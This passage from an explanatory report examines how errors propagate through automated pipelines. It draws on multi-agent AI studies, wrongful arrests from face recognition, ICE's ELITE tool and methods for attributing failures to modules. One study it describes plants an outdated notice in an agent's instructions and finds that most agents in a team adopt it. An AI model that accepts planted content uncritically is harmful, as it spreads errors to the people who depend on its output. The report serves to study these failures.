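The amplification factor predicts task success poorly. Debating agents had a higher factor than coordinated ones but solved slightly more tasks, and the factor had no significant effect of its own in the study's statistical model. The type of task mattered much more. Adding a coordinator and helpers raised success in financial analysis from 35% to 63%, but cut it from 57% to 28% in a planning game where each move depends on the last.

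Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *From Spark to Fire*, measured how one error spreads through teams of AI agents built with six popular frameworks. They planted a plausible but outdated notice about a change of data source in the first agent's instructions, then counted how many agents relied on it. In five of the six frameworks, every agent eventually adopted the notice, even in some teams that included a reviewer.

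In their model, each message has a chance β of passing the error on. For teams in which all agents talk to one another, they estimated β at 0.37 per round. At that rate, an agent that hears the false claim from one other agent adopts it 37% of the time, and one that hears it from three adopts it 1 − 0.63³ = 75% of the time. For chains, where each agent hears from only one other, they estimated β at 0.92. The chance that an agent would later drop the claim was close to zero in every arrangement.

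How far an error spread depended on where it started. In two frameworks with a coordinator, an error planted in the coordinator reached every agent, while one planted in a worker reached only 10% of agents in one framework and 16% in the other.

These measurements show how an error spreads once it exists, not how often agents make one. The method may also exaggerate the spread, because agents are supposed to rely on their instructions and might be less likely to accept a mistake from another agent. Xie and colleagues also report that later corrections allow more harm, but they measure harm by the amount of contaminated text produced before the correction, which would grow with time even if late corrections were just as effective.

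### What carries over to a three-module pipeline

The benefits agency's pipeline is too short for most of the dispute about long chains to matter. If three modules are each right 99% of the time, all three are right in 97% to 99% of cases, no matter how their errors are related. A half-life wouldn't help the agency much either, because its modules do different jobs and have no common failure rate per minute of work. Self-conditioning doesn't affect a statistical scoring model that treats each file separately, though an identity module that matches new records against its own earlier links has a similar weakness.

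The agency also shouldn't expect to do better than the product rule predicts, even though the agents in *APIFlow-Bench* did. An agent can retry a failed request, find another route or skip a subtask that turns out not to matter. The agency's pipeline runs each module once, in a fixed order, and an officer will rarely reach an overpaid person unless all three modules are right.

Zhao's finding that the same steps can be harder in a longer task does apply. A scoring module that did well on a vendor's short, tidy files may do worse on the long files that the identity module assembles from many sources. The agency therefore has to test each module on the inputs it will receive in the running pipeline.

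Here too, the effect of an error depends on where it occurs. The identity module feeds both the scoring and tracking modules, so it resembles the coordinator in Xie and colleagues' experiment. A false match can cause a wrong score and send the officer to the wrong home, while a tracking error affects only the visit.

Wang and colleagues' agents often received evidence that contradicted an error but ignored it. The agency's scoring module may never receive such evidence, for example if the joined file keeps only one of the two Janas' postcodes.

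## What has gone wrong when such pipelines were used on people?

The easiest failures to count come from systems that matched people on very few details. TransUnion, one of the three large US credit bureaus, sold businesses an alert that compared a customer's name with a Treasury Department list of terrorists, drug traffickers and others with whom American companies may not do business. According to the Supreme Court's 2021 opinion in *TransUnion LLC v. Ramirez*, the comparison used only first and last names.

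In 2011, Sergio Ramirez and his wife tried to buy a car in California. The dealer ran a credit check, and TransUnion's report included an alert that his name matched the Treasury's list. A salesman refused to sell him the car, so his wife bought it in her own name. The false match was the primary error, and it led to the salesman's refusal.

Comparing birth dates would have prevented most errors of this kind. With the m and u values given earlier for English hospital records, a mismatch on day, month and year of birth lowers the match weight by 11.6 points, which divides the odds of a match by about 3,000. The Treasury's list often includes birth dates, and a credit bureau normally has its customers' birth dates too. The dealer could also have compared them before turning Ramirez away.

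Ramirez sued on behalf of 8,185 people whose files contained such alerts. During the seven months the case covered, TransUnion sent businesses reports on 1,853 of them. The other 6,332 also had false matches on file, but no business received them. The court ruled five to four that only the 1,853 had suffered a concrete enough harm to sue over TransUnion's matching. All 8,185 had an identity error, and for about 23% of them it reached the next module in the pipeline. The remaining errors could still cause harm if someone requested those reports.

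These figures don't give an error rate, since they don't include the number of people TransUnion screened or the number of correct alerts.

### Name and birth date are not enough in a large file

The Kansas secretary of state's office ran the Interstate Voter Registration Crosscheck for a group of US states. The program compared the states' voter lists and reported pairs of registrations with the same first name, last name and date of birth. Officials could then suspect that one person had registered, or even voted, in two states.

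With lists this large, many such pairs of registrations belong to different people. If 1,000 voters share a common name and their birth dates are spread evenly over 60 years, about 23 pairs among them will have the same full birth date by chance. Even a correct match may not indicate wrongdoing, because people who move to another state often stay on the old list while voting only in the new state. Users of Crosscheck's output therefore still had to judge whether the two registrations belonged to one person and whether that person had done something wrong.

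*One Person, One Vote* (Goel, Meredith and colleagues, 2020) estimated that about one voter in 4,000 voted twice in the 2012 presidential election, and an audit suggested that the true rate may be lower. Electronic records of who voted contain small errors, and when a poll worker marks the wrong person as having voted, an honest voter can seem to have voted twice.

They also examined a proposed remedy of deleting the older registration whenever two shared a name and birth date. In the states where they could check matches against Social Security numbers, this rule could have impeded about 300 legitimate votes for each double vote it prevented. The cause was a low base rate, as it was for the benefits agency's wasted visits.

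An official could have caught many of these errors by writing to both addresses or comparing the last four digits of the Social Security numbers. If the system deletes a registration automatically, no official has the chance to make these checks, and the voter may learn of the mistake only at the polling station.

### Arrests that began with a face

Face recognition searches with a picture instead of names and dates. The software turns a face into a list of numbers, compares it with the lists for stored photographs and returns the most similar people, called candidates. Police then have to find out whether any candidate is the person in the picture.

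In April 2025, a man in Jacksonville, Florida, bought a car from someone he had met in a grocery store parking lot, then learned that it was stolen. Investigators ran surveillance footage of the seller through face recognition software, which returned Jalil Richardson of Charlotte, North Carolina, as an "85 percent match" (Lancaster, 2026, *He Spent Over 80 Days in Jail After Florida Cops Arrested Him*). Richardson spent 33 days in jail in North Carolina and another 53 in Jacksonville before prosecutors dropped the charges.

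An 85% match score measures how similar two images are, not the chance that the person is guilty. To turn it into a probability, one would need to know how often the software gives such a score to strangers and how many strangers' images it searched. As with Jana's records, a larger collection contains more lookalikes.

Two other cases were similar. Robert Dillon was arrested in 2023 after an investigator at the same sheriff's office searched for a face from grainy footage. Angela Lipps was arrested in Tennessee in July 2025 after police in Fargo, North Dakota, used facial recognition in a bank fraud case. TechSpot's *Grandmother jailed for six months after facial recognition mistake* (2026) describes US Marshals arresting her at gunpoint while she was babysitting four children.

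| Person | Crime under investigation | Evidence against the match | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jalil Richardson | Sale of a stolen car in Jacksonville | Lived 400 miles away, and time cards showed him at work | 86 days in jail |
| Robert Dillon | Attempt to lure a child in Jacksonville Beach | Lived and worked 300 miles away | Arrest and charges |
| Angela Lipps | Bank fraud in Fargo | Bank records placed her in Tennessee | About six months in jail |

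In all three cases, the first error came after the face search, when police turned a candidate into a suspect. A face search is meant to return people who look alike, and it will usually return someone even if the culprit's photograph isn't in the collection. *With wrongful arrests, Jacksonville police show how not to use facial recognition* (McConvey, 2026) criticizes officers in the Jacksonville cases for treating candidates as grounds for arrest instead of leads to investigate. A call to Richardson's employer might have ended the matter before anyone went to his door.

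The courts have not settled who is responsible. Ratanpal's *Tennessee woman sues Fargo, city detective over AI-aided arrest* (2026) reports that Fargo's police at first denied any wrongdoing, but their chief at the time admitted in March 2026 that the investigation had contained errors. Lipps sued the city and a detective in September for $10 million. Electric 94.9's *Fargo Police ask judge to dismiss Elizabethton resident’s $10 million suit* (2026) reports that the city asked a federal judge in early December to dismiss the case. Dillon has also sued, with help from the American Civil Liberties Union, and ABC News' *Man sues law enforcement* (2026) reports that his suit names several agencies.

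Records of a wrongful arrest can remain after the charges are gone. Payne (2026), in *How AI-powered bungling by Florida cops cost a father his freedom*, investigated the arrest of another innocent man in Jacksonville, whom the article calls Nick. A judge ordered the authorities to expunge his case, but they failed to remove a police report. Any later system that reads such reports would receive the error with nothing to mark it as a mistake.

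Lancaster cites an ACLU count of at least 15 people arrested since 2019 because of bad face recognition results. The count includes only cases that came to light, and calculating an error rate would also require the number of searches and the number of arrests that followed from them. Even a low rate would not lessen the harm to Richardson, who told a local television station that he had lost his job, his house and custody of two of his children.

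### ELITE, a map of people to arrest

The tool closest to this report's three-module pipeline is ELITE (Enhanced Leads Identification & Targeting for Enforcement), which the data analysis company Palantir supplies to US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE). 404 Media's *‘ELITE’*, published in January 2026, made the tool widely known by describing a leaked user guide and an officer's sworn testimony.

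According to the guide, an officer sees potential targets as points on a map and can select them one at a time or by drawing a shape around an area. Each point opens a file with the person's name, photograph, date of birth, immigration number and address. The file also names the source of the address, such as the Department of Health and Human Services, and gives an "address confidence score" out of 100. The guide's two examples are 98.95 and 77.25. Supervisors approve the selections before officers go out.

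The score depends on where the address came from and how recent it is, which seems a sensible way to estimate whether an address is out of date. The score apparently doesn't measure whether the records in the file all belong to one person, or whether that person can lawfully be deported. So if a false match gave someone a stranger's new address from a reliable agency, the score could be high. The guide does tell officers to check each target's "removability" before they act.

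An ICE officer identified as JB testified about the tool in December 2025, in a lawsuit over arrests in Oregon. In a letter to the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), the Office of Rep. Goldman (2026) quotes the officer as saying that "the app could say 100 percent, and it's wrong", because the person doesn't live there. JB called the score a probability and said there is no such thing as 100%. This testimony shows that the highest scores are sometimes wrong, but one officer's recollection can't establish how often.

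JB also explained that officers prefer areas with many points to a single house that has perhaps a 10% chance of being the target's home. That makes sense for choosing an area, but it causes problems when officers stop a particular person there. Suppose 200 people live in an apartment complex and the map shows 40 points there, each with a 50% chance of being right. About 20 of the residents would then be people on the map, so someone who walks out of the building has about a 10% chance of being one of them.

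Even those 20 may be in the country legally. Biometric Update's *ICE surveillance app comes under scrutiny in Oregon court fight* summarizes testimony that officers looked for people with an "immigration nexus", which could mean little more than earlier contact with the immigration authorities. The term could cover people who had immigrated lawfully and since become citizens.

### One morning in Woodburn

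The Oregon case is the fullest public account of such tools being used in sequence. On 30 October 2025, ICE officers waited outside an apartment complex in Woodburn. JB's testimony suggested that the officers had used ELITE to generate leads for the operation. In a group chat, one officer called the place "target rich", meaning that several vehicles there belonged to people with a criminal record or an immigration nexus.

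The officers sent number plates to a colleague, who looked up the owners in a database. They saw a man get into a white van, ran its plate and concluded that its registered owner was on a target list. They followed the van and stopped it without confirming who was driving. They broke a window and pulled out a 45-year-old woman, known in court papers as M-J-M-A-.

An officer then photographed her with Mobile Fortify, ICE's face recognition app. The app returned a "similar person", and the officer wasn't sure whether it was her. A second search returned somebody else. The officers arrested her anyway, and ICE took her to a detention centre in Tacoma, Washington, the same day.

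Each step gave information about something slightly different from what the officers needed to know. The map covered an area, the plate identified a vehicle's owner, and the face search measured resemblance. The first clear gap was between the van's owner and the people inside it, and the officers might have closed it by asking for names before acting on the match. The second face search was another chance to stop, because the two searches returned different people and couldn't both be right.

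Judge Mustafa Kasubhai wrote in February 2026 that officers had been "casting dragnets" over towns where they believed farm workers lived. According to Clearinghouse's *M-J-M-A v. Wamsley*, he barred ICE from making warrantless immigration arrests in Oregon unless the officer first has grounds to believe that the particular person is likely to escape before the officer can get a warrant. The government appealed in April. Habeas Dockets' *M-J-M-A v. Wamsley* lists the case as still active in November. The ruling is preliminary and concerns how officers decided to arrest people, not how accurate ELITE or Mobile Fortify is.

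### What the agency and the company say

DHS describes ELITE much more narrowly than the user guide does. Its *AI Use Case Inventory* states that language models extract addresses from documents such as criminal records and warrants, and that the outputs "are limited to normalized address data", meaning addresses in a standard format. Officers review the results, which DHS maintains are not a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect anyone. DHS therefore classed ELITE as "not high-impact", which exempts it from stricter risk-management rules.

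Engelberg-Nolan, Haberman and Brosnan (2026), in *From Records to Raids*, see a conflict between this account and the reported use. The two may be easier to reconcile than the paper suggests, if DHS is describing only the part of ELITE that uses language models. But even a module that only extracts addresses could have a wide effect, because it runs early in the pipeline. If it reads a lawyer's address on a warrant as the suspect's home, every later step could inherit the mistake.

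Palantir's position is harder to establish. Neither the company nor DHS answered questions from 404 Media, Bove (*Palantir/ICE connections draw fire as questions raised about tool tracking Medicaid data*, 2026) or Loftus (*ICE Gave New Hires Access to Restricted Info on Palantir App*, 2026). In an internal document that 404 Media had obtained earlier, Palantir described its work with ICE as "intended to promote government efficiency, transparency, and accountability".

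Other claims about ELITE go beyond what the guide and the testimony establish. Senator Ron Wyden of Oregon told 404 Media that the app proves ICE's operations are completely indiscriminate. The guide's address scores and its instruction to check each target don't fit that description, although the Woodburn arrest shows that such an instruction may achieve little. Five ICE officials told Loftus that the app is standard on deportation officers' phones and that some of their colleagues work without completed background checks.

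No error rate for ELITE is publicly known. The DHS inventory gives no accuracy figure, and Engelberg-Nolan and colleagues found in September 2026 that the public still lacked information about the tool's accuracy, its exact data sources and its safeguards for human review. Its inputs may also be growing. Kimery (2026) reports in *ICE voter data, nonprofit investigations expose expansive surveillance machinery* that ICE records show plans to move voter data into ELITE. Each new source would have to be matched to the people already on file, which risks false matches like those in Crosscheck.

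### The human reviewer as the last module

In nearly all these cases, the machine's output caused harm only after a person, such as a car salesman, a detective or an arresting officer, acted on it. DHS argues that ELITE's effects are limited because a person reviews its output. But human reviewers are also components of the pipeline, with their own error rate, which psychologists have measured for faces.

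White, Dunn and colleagues (2015), in *Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software*, tested people on a system for detecting fraudulent passport applications. The software picked possible matches from a large database, and participants had to decide whether the applicant was among them. They were wrong more than half the time for adult applicants and more than 60% of the time for children. Passport officers who used the system in their daily work did no better than students. Specially trained facial examiners were 20 percentage points more accurate, so people can do better at this task, but routine practice evidently isn't enough.

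The task is hard partly because of how the software chooses photographs. Two random strangers usually look different enough that almost anyone can tell them apart. A face search filters out these easy cases and shows the reviewer the strangers who look most like the suspect. A detective therefore learns very little from a strong resemblance, because the software chose the photograph for that resemblance.

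Reviewers also tend to adopt the machine's answer. In *Human–Computer Interaction in Face Matching* (2018), Fysh and Bindemann showed people pairs of faces already labelled, usually correctly, as the same person or as two different people. In all three experiments, people were less accurate when the label was wrong.

In *Human-algorithm teaming in face recognition*, Howard, Rabbitt and Sirotin (2020) asked 376 volunteers to rate how similar two faces were. Some first saw an earlier decision on the pair, which they believed came from a computer or another person, and others saw none. Seeing an earlier decision changed how much resemblance volunteers required before calling a pair a match, but it didn't make them any worse at telling matching pairs from non-matching ones. The effect was equally strong whether the decision supposedly came from a person or a computer, even though the volunteers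 trusted people less than computers at this task.

This is more worrying than inattention would be, because telling reviewers to look carefully may not help if they already do. These were laboratory tasks with no arrest at stake, and a real detective might be more cautious. But arrest targets give officers a reason to accept weaker matches, and an ICE officer in the Oregon case testified that the team had verbal orders to aim for eight arrests a day.

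A reviewer who sees only the pipeline's own output can't correct its errors by being more careful. Suppose the benefits agency flags 200 people, of whom 100 really have undeclared wages and 100 have a stranger's wages on file. An officer who reads the joined files finds a claim and a salary in every one. False matches therefore look the same as real fraud, and the officer's approval adds no evidence that a case is genuine. If the officer approves 95% of each group, 190 cases go ahead and half of them are still wrong.

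If the officer asks each employer for the worker's full address and date of birth, and as a result approves 95% of the correct cases but only 5% of the wrong ones, then 100 cases go ahead and 95 of them are right. The improvement comes from information that the identity module never had. Richardson's time cards and Lipps's bank records held this kind of information, and both existed before the police made an arrest.

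## When a pipeline fails, how can the responsible module be found?

The most direct way is to rerun a failed case with one module's output corrected and the other modules unchanged, and see whether the final decision comes out right. This method is called oracle substitution. The tracking researchers used it when they gave their trackers perfect boxes instead of the detector's.

Suppose the engineer is investigating the officer's visit to the claimant Jana, whose file contained another Jana's wages. If the engineer separated the two women's records, the claimant's score would be low and nobody would visit her. Substituting the correct address would change nothing, because the officer already had it.

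The scoring module's score of 0.9 was correct for the file it received, so a perfect scoring module would have given the same score and the visit would still have happened. An engineer who replaces it with the score that fits Jana's real circumstances would prevent the visit, and might wrongly blame the scoring module. To find primary errors, the engineer has to replace a module's output with the best output possible from the input it actually received.

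### Correcting an image-captioning system by hand

*On Human Intellect and Machine Failures* (Nushi, Kamar and colleagues, 2017) applies the method to a system that captions photographs. A detector lists words for the objects and activities in the picture. A language model turns these words into 500 possible captions without receiving the picture. A reranker then picks the caption that fits the picture best.

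Paid online workers rated the captions for 1,000 photographs and found 57.8% of them satisfactory. Workers then corrected each module's output. They added missing words to the detector's list and removed wrong ones, deleted captions that were clumsy or made no sense, and chose the best of the reranker's top ten captions. Those who corrected the language model's captions didn't see the photographs, so they had only the information that a better language model would have had.

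| Corrected module | Satisfactory captions | Gain in points | Relative gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57.8% | | |
| Detector | 68.0% | 10.2 | 18% |
| Language model | 59.3% | 1.5 | 3% |
| Reranker | 73.6% | 15.8 | 27% |
| All three | 86.9% | 29.1 | 50% |

The system's designers had assumed that a better detector would help more than a better reranker, so without this test they might have worked on the wrong module.

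The three separate gains add up to 27.5 points, slightly less than the 29.1 points from all the corrections together, so on balance the corrections were more effective in combination. Even with all of them, 13.1% of the captions remained unsatisfactory. One caption failed to mention a guitar because the word wasn't in the system's vocabulary. The benefits agency would also be left with some errors, since no module can match a wage that an employer never reported.

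Some corrections made captions worse. For a picture of a teddy bear wearing glasses, the detector had wrongly listed a computer. After workers corrected the list, the language model assigned such a low probability to a teddy bear with glasses that it described a person instead. Across all 1,000 photographs, correcting only the words for activities lowered the share of satisfactory captions from 57.8% to 57.1%. An engineer who tests corrections only on failed cases would miss this damage because it occurs in cases the system previously got right. Improving the module itself can also make the system's output worse, even after engineers retrain the rest of the system.

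Oracle substitution also tends to favour late modules. The reranker comes last, so no other module can spoil its output, but a correction to the detector can be undone by either of the two modules after it. *Where Did It Go Wrong?*, a study of agents that navigate by following spoken-style directions, found the same pattern.

Repair rates in this 2026 study ranged from 81% to 97% and were lower for perception, memory and planning than for the final choice of action.

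In self-driving software, *MoDitector* (2025) reports that replacing the perception or prediction module's output with a correct one prevented about 89% of safety violations, while doing the same for the planning or control module prevented 100%. But the "correct" output for planning and control was to brake immediately. Braking prevents many collisions regardless of their cause, so the 100% is weak evidence that these two modules were at fault. Likewise, an officer who knew the truth about every claimant would prevent all of the agency's wrongful visits, including those that began with a false match.

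### When a failure needs two repairs

Suppose the agency investigates 100 overpaid people whom its officers failed to reach. Correcting the identity module alone leaves 80 of them unreached. Correcting the tracking module alone leaves 70, and correcting both leaves 20. How much each module seems to matter then depends on which one the engineer repairs first:

| Order of repair | People reached by repairing identity | People reached by repairing tracking |
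|---|---|---|
| Identity first | 20 | 60 |
| Tracking first | 50 | 30 |
| Average | 35 | 45 |

The averages in the last row are the Shapley shares, named after Lloyd Shapley. According to *Who Gets the Reward & Who Gets the Blame?* (2025), he introduced them in 1953 as the only fair way to divide what a group achieves. "Fair" means meeting certain conditions, such as giving equal shares to members who contribute equally. The two shares add up to the 80 people whom the repairs reach together. The other 20 need something else, such as a better scoring module.

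An officer reaches an overpaid person only if every module is right, so the figures also show how the errors overlap. Twenty people needed only the identity repair, 30 needed only the tracking repair and 30 needed both. People who move house often could easily be in the last group. The Shapley method divides that group equally between the two modules, which gives 20 + 15 = 35 for identity and 30 + 15 = 45 for tracking.

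The identity module's share of 35 therefore differs from the number of cases in which it made an error, which is at least 50. It also differs from the number of cases that repairing the module would rescue, which is 20 if the agency repairs nothing else and 50 if it has already repaired the tracking module. An agency that can afford only one repair should compare the 20 cases rescued by repairing the identity module with the 30 rescued by repairing the tracking module, and also consider what each repair costs.

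Other failures require two errors, so correcting either one prevents them. If a reviewer approves Jana's case without noticing the identity module's false match, the visit happens only because both were wrong. In 100 such cases, correcting either the module or the reviewer would prevent all 100 visits. Adding the two figures would count every case twice, whereas Shapley shares attribute 50 cases to each.

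In *Causal Agent Replay*, Shah (2026) tested this calculation on a simulated run that failed only if two particular steps both went wrong. The estimated shares were 0.44 and 0.45 for those steps and about zero for an irrelevant third step. Their sum was close to the correct total of 0.91. An exact calculation needs the result of every combination of repairs, which means 8 combinations for three modules and 1,024 for ten. To reduce the computation, Shah estimates the shares from a random sample of repair orders.

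### The first mistake or the missed check

Engineers often want to identify a single responsible step, especially in long runs by language-model agents, where a step is one action by one agent. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) identifies this step as the decisive error, defined as the earliest mistake whose correction would have turned the failure into a success.

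Their formal definition assumes that everything after the correction also goes right. Read literally, the definition makes the first mistake decisive, even if it did no harm. Some later researchers instead ask what would happen if the agents continued on their own after the correction, an approach closer to oracle substitution.

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, look for the point at which failure became inevitable. If a later module is supposed to catch an error, the run can still be saved until that module misses it. In their example, one agent makes up a fact, but they hold the verifier responsible because it fails to notice two steps later.

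Now suppose the identity module links the two Janas. The agency requires a reviewer to confirm each claimant's date of birth and address with the employer before a visit, but the reviewer approves the case without calling. The identity module is responsible under Zhang and colleagues' definition, because its false match is the earliest mistake whose correction prevents the visit, but the reviewer is responsible under Chen and colleagues' definition.

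The second answer depends on the reviewer's job and information. If she was supposed to check only the amount of the overpayment, catching the false match was not her job, and responsibility returns to the identity module. The case is less clear if she was supposed to check identity but had only the joined file, which looks the same as a file from a real fraud case. She failed at her task, but that failure was practically inevitable by the time she received the file.

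Shah proposes another rule, which selects the last step at which a new decision could still have rescued the run. That step would often be the reviewer's too, but the rule applies whether or not anyone had asked her to check.

An agency that counts its failures by either of the first two definitions could easily draw the wrong conclusion about what to fix. Suppose 100 false matches reach the reviewer each year and she stops 60. The remaining 40 count entirely against the identity module under one definition and entirely against the reviewer under the other. Halving the number of false matches would cut the failures to 20, and so would raising the share that the reviewer stops from 60% to 80%. The agency should choose the cheaper change, but it can't tell from either count which one that is.

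### How well can language models find the fault?

Finding the responsible module by reading logs takes a long time. Zhang and colleagues collected 184 failed runs from 127 systems of language-model agents, which were trying to answer questions that required web searches and other tools. Three experts spent 84 hours in total labelling the agent and step responsible for each failure. The resulting dataset, Who&When, became a standard test for methods that automate this labelling.

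The language model GPT-4o did poorly at first at finding the source of a failure. The best method for naming the responsible agent was right 53.5% of the time, compared with about 21% for random guessing. The best method for naming the faulty step was right 14.2% of the time, barely better than the roughly 12% expected from guessing.

Different methods also worked best for the two tasks. GPT-4o identified the responsible agent most accurately when it received the whole log at once, perhaps because it could compare what the different agents had done. It identified the step most accurately when it read the log one step at a time and stopped at the first mistake it found. In the longest logs (93 to 130 steps), every method had close to zero accuracy at finding the step.

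Part of the difficulty came from the logs, which recorded what each agent produced but not everything it had received. Chen and colleagues built another dataset, TraceElephant, from 220 failures of three agent systems that includes each agent's instructions and inputs. Their best method that used only the records found the responsible module in 65.9% of cases and the responsible step in 30.3%. When they hid the inputs and the description of the system, these figures fell to about 54% and 17%. Letting the method rerun parts of a failed task raised the accuracy for steps to 33.3% but barely changed the accuracy for modules.

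All these TraceElephant figures come from tests in which the method was given the correct answer to the original task. Without that answer, accuracy fell from 65.9% to 59.1% for modules and from 30.3% to 26.1% for steps. The benefits agency would often lack the correct answer, since it may not know whether a claimant was really overpaid.

The agency should keep each module's input as well as its output. Suppose its log contains the score of 0.9 but not the joined file behind it, and a clerk later separates the two Janas' records. An investigator would then find a high score next to an ordinary file and might conclude that the scoring module had malfunctioned.

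### Tracing an error through the log

*Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Liao, Zhai and colleagues, October 2026) presents a more accurate method. It traces the wrong final answer back through the steps that supplied information for it. A language model then goes through those steps in order and marks where an error entered, where later steps passed it on, and where an agent corrected it. The method separately looks for loops in which agents keep repeating an action without progress. This leaves at most four candidate steps, and the model estimates which correction would have prevented the failure.

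Both methods in the table used GPT-4o without access to the correct answers. The 2025 row gives the best result for each column, and Who&When's two groups of runs appear separately:

| | Agent, hand-built system | Step, hand-built system | Agent, automatically built systems | Step, automatically built systems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random guess | 12% | 4% | 29% | 19% |
| Zhang and colleagues, 2025 | 53% | 9% | 51% | 17% |
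| Liao and colleagues, 2026 | 74% | 33% | 67% | 50% |

The improvement over 2025 is large and can't come from a stronger model. It seems to come from following the flow of information. When Liao and colleagues removed that part and kept only the search for loops, accuracy at finding the responsible step fell from 33% to 2% in the hand-built system and from 50% to 13% in the others.

The new method's lead over the previous best method is less certain. In the hand-built system's 58 runs, it found 32.8% of the steps, compared with 29.3% for the previous best, a difference of only two runs.

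Models trained for the task can score higher still. *ASCon* (Jiang, Ran and colleagues, 2026) reports 81.0% for agents and 63.3% for steps on the TracerTraj dataset. These figures aren't comparable with the ones above, because TracerTraj contains different runs and has automatically generated labels.

### Why steps are harder to find than modules

Finding the responsible action is harder than finding the responsible agent, partly because an agent may act dozens of times in a run. A method can therefore identify the right agent but the wrong action, which is why *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) calls agent accuracy the coarser measure.

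The agency's three modules each run once per case, but the same difficulty arises inside the identity module. In the earlier example of two women with 10 and 15 records, 24 links held the merged group together, and only one was false. An investigator who notices two birth dates in the file can quickly tell that the identity module made a mistake, but she still has to find the false link to repair the file.

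Early mistakes are particularly hard to spot because they may look reasonable until much later. A poor plan, for example, may become apparent only after several searches have failed. Late mistakes are easier to catch because they often contradict something already in the log. In one of the systems that Chen and colleagues studied, their method identified 52% of the decisive steps that occurred in the last third of a run but only 8% of those in the first third.

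People also find the responsible step harder to identify than the responsible module. Chen and colleagues' annotators, before discussing their answers, had an agreement score of 0.72 for the module and 0.64 for the step, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. Experts disagreed more in *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2026), which asked three of them to mark every step that had contributed to a failure. Of the steps that anyone marked, 56% were marked by only one expert and 16% by all three. Experts could disagree because they had different ideas of a good strategy. For example, one might expect an agent to search the web first, while another would accept it writing a program instead.

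Some of the errors attributed to language models may be errors in the labels. In *DoVer*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025) re-examined 29 runs from Who&When and considered the label uncertain in 14 of them. In nine of these, the agents had made several separate attempts at the task, each with its own mistakes. GPT-5 picked the labelled step in 53% of the 15 clear runs but only 7% of the 14 uncertain ones, while GPT-4o picked it in 44% and 24%. The samples are small, but they suggest that a stronger model can look worse when the labels are uncertain.

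Unreliable diagnoses can still be useful in aggregate. In Who&When's hand-built system, all three of Zhang and colleagues' methods correctly identified the agent that caused the most failures, although they were often wrong about individual runs. That might be enough for an agency deciding which module to improve, but a claimant who wants to know why an officer came to her door needs a correct diagnosis of her own case.

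### Testing a diagnosis by acting on it

Engineers can test a diagnosis without relying on labels by making the suggested repair and rerunning the task. Ma and colleagues had a language model propose a faulty step, edit the instructions at that point and restart the agents from there. On the Who&When tasks, about 18% of these attempts succeeded. Different edits sometimes fixed the same run, so there wasn't always a single responsible step. Roughly 60% of the attempts were inconclusive, often because the agents didn't or couldn't follow the new instruction, so a failed repair doesn't prove that the diagnosis was wrong.

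A successful repair can also mislead, since an agent may do better on a second try even without the repair. *ReplayRCA* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) corrects for this in a simulated back office for an online shop, where agents issue refunds, handle recalls and book damaged stock. A model reads a failed run and may replace one action. The original agent then continues from that point five times with the replacement and five times with its original action, which serves as a placebo. The model's score is the difference between the two success rates.

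Grok 4.7, the best of 13 recent models, raised the success rate by 51.3 percentage points on 62 failures, five of which no model could repair. The differences between models weren't statistically significant, so the ranking means little. The overall result is much more encouraging than the early Who&When figures, especially since these runs averaged 66 steps. But the two tests measure different things, because Canale and Soulis give credit for any action that rescues the run, even if the original mistake happened earlier.

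A model that is good at explaining failures may not be good at preventing them. Canale and Soulis had five models watch runs as they happened, with one chance to replace an action before it took effect. GPT-6.1 Sol was among the best at diagnosing finished runs but the weakest of the five at this task.

The agency's identity module gives the same links every time it processes the same records, so the agency can test a fix without rerunning the old version as a control. A human reviewer might approve a file on Monday and reject it on Tuesday, even if nothing has changed. To find out whether a clearer form would have prevented her mistake, the agency would have to compare a review using the clearer form with a second review using the old one.

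### Causing a failure and answering for it

All these methods search for a change that would have led to a different outcome, but many such changes have nothing to do with blame. The officer wouldn't have visited Jana if her parents had given her another name, but nobody would hold them responsible for the visit. Legal and moral responsibility also depend on what people had a duty to do and whether they had a fair chance to do it.

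Responsibility lies with the people who build and run a module, not the module itself. A manager may have set the match threshold too low in order to spend less on clerks, or a vendor may have advertised a precision measured on a small sample. Oracle substitution can show that the false match caused the visit, but finding either of these people also requires investigating the decisions behind the module.

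Chen and colleagues' definition is closer to a judgment about duty, because it depends on whose job it was to catch the error. It could still be unfair to the reviewer. If the agency gave her two minutes per file and no way to contact employers, identifying her step as the responsible one can help an engineer improve the review, but it isn't a good reason to discipline her.

Shapley shares don't determine who should pay, either. In the example with 100 unreached people, the method split the 30 shared cases equally between the identity and tracking modules. It would have done so even if one supplier had been careful and the other had ignored repeated warnings.

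The law may also treat people affected by the same kind of error differently. In the Ramirez case, only those whose false alerts had reached a business could sue over the matching.

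## How should a whole pipeline be tested?

After an engineer repairs a faulty module, it may pass its own test without the whole pipeline improving. In much ordinary software, though, it would be fair to conclude from the passed test that the pipeline has improved. *Feature Interactions on Steroids* (Kästner, Kang and Apel, 2021) gives the example of a program that works out a tax return in three steps. Rules determine the right output of each step for every input, so if every step follows its rules, the return is right.

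Nobody can write such rules for a machine-learned module. Engineers train one because they can't define exactly what a high-risk file looks like, and they may accept 95% accuracy. A later module may then rely on the particular mistakes that remain. Even ordinary programs can clash. Kästner and colleagues describe two blog plugins that each work well alone. One looks for a weather tag that ends in a colon and a bracket, and the other turns a colon and a bracket into a smiley. If the smiley plugin runs first, it breaks the weather tag.

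### When a better module makes the results worse

*Fixes That Fail* (Wu, Guo and colleagues, 2021) calls an update a self-defeating improvement if the updated module does better on its own test but a module that depends on it does worse, even after engineers retrain the later modules. The calibration problem described earlier was milder, because better links made the scoring model's predictions worse only until the analyst refitted it.

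To explain how this can happen, Wu and colleagues split the later module's error into three parts. Let L be its actual error and L* the lowest error anyone could achieve from the original data. Let L_v be the lowest error achievable from the earlier module's output, and L_H the lowest that a later module of the chosen type could achieve from that output. Then

L − L* = (L_v − L*) + (L_H − L_v) + (L − L_H).

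The upstream error, L_v − L*, arises when the earlier module loses or distorts something the later one needs. The downstream approximation error, L_H − L_v, is large if the later module is too simple for its input, for example if it can only separate two classes with a straight line. The downstream estimation error, L − L_H, comes from having too little training data to find the best model of the chosen type. An update can make the earlier module more accurate and still increase any of these three errors.

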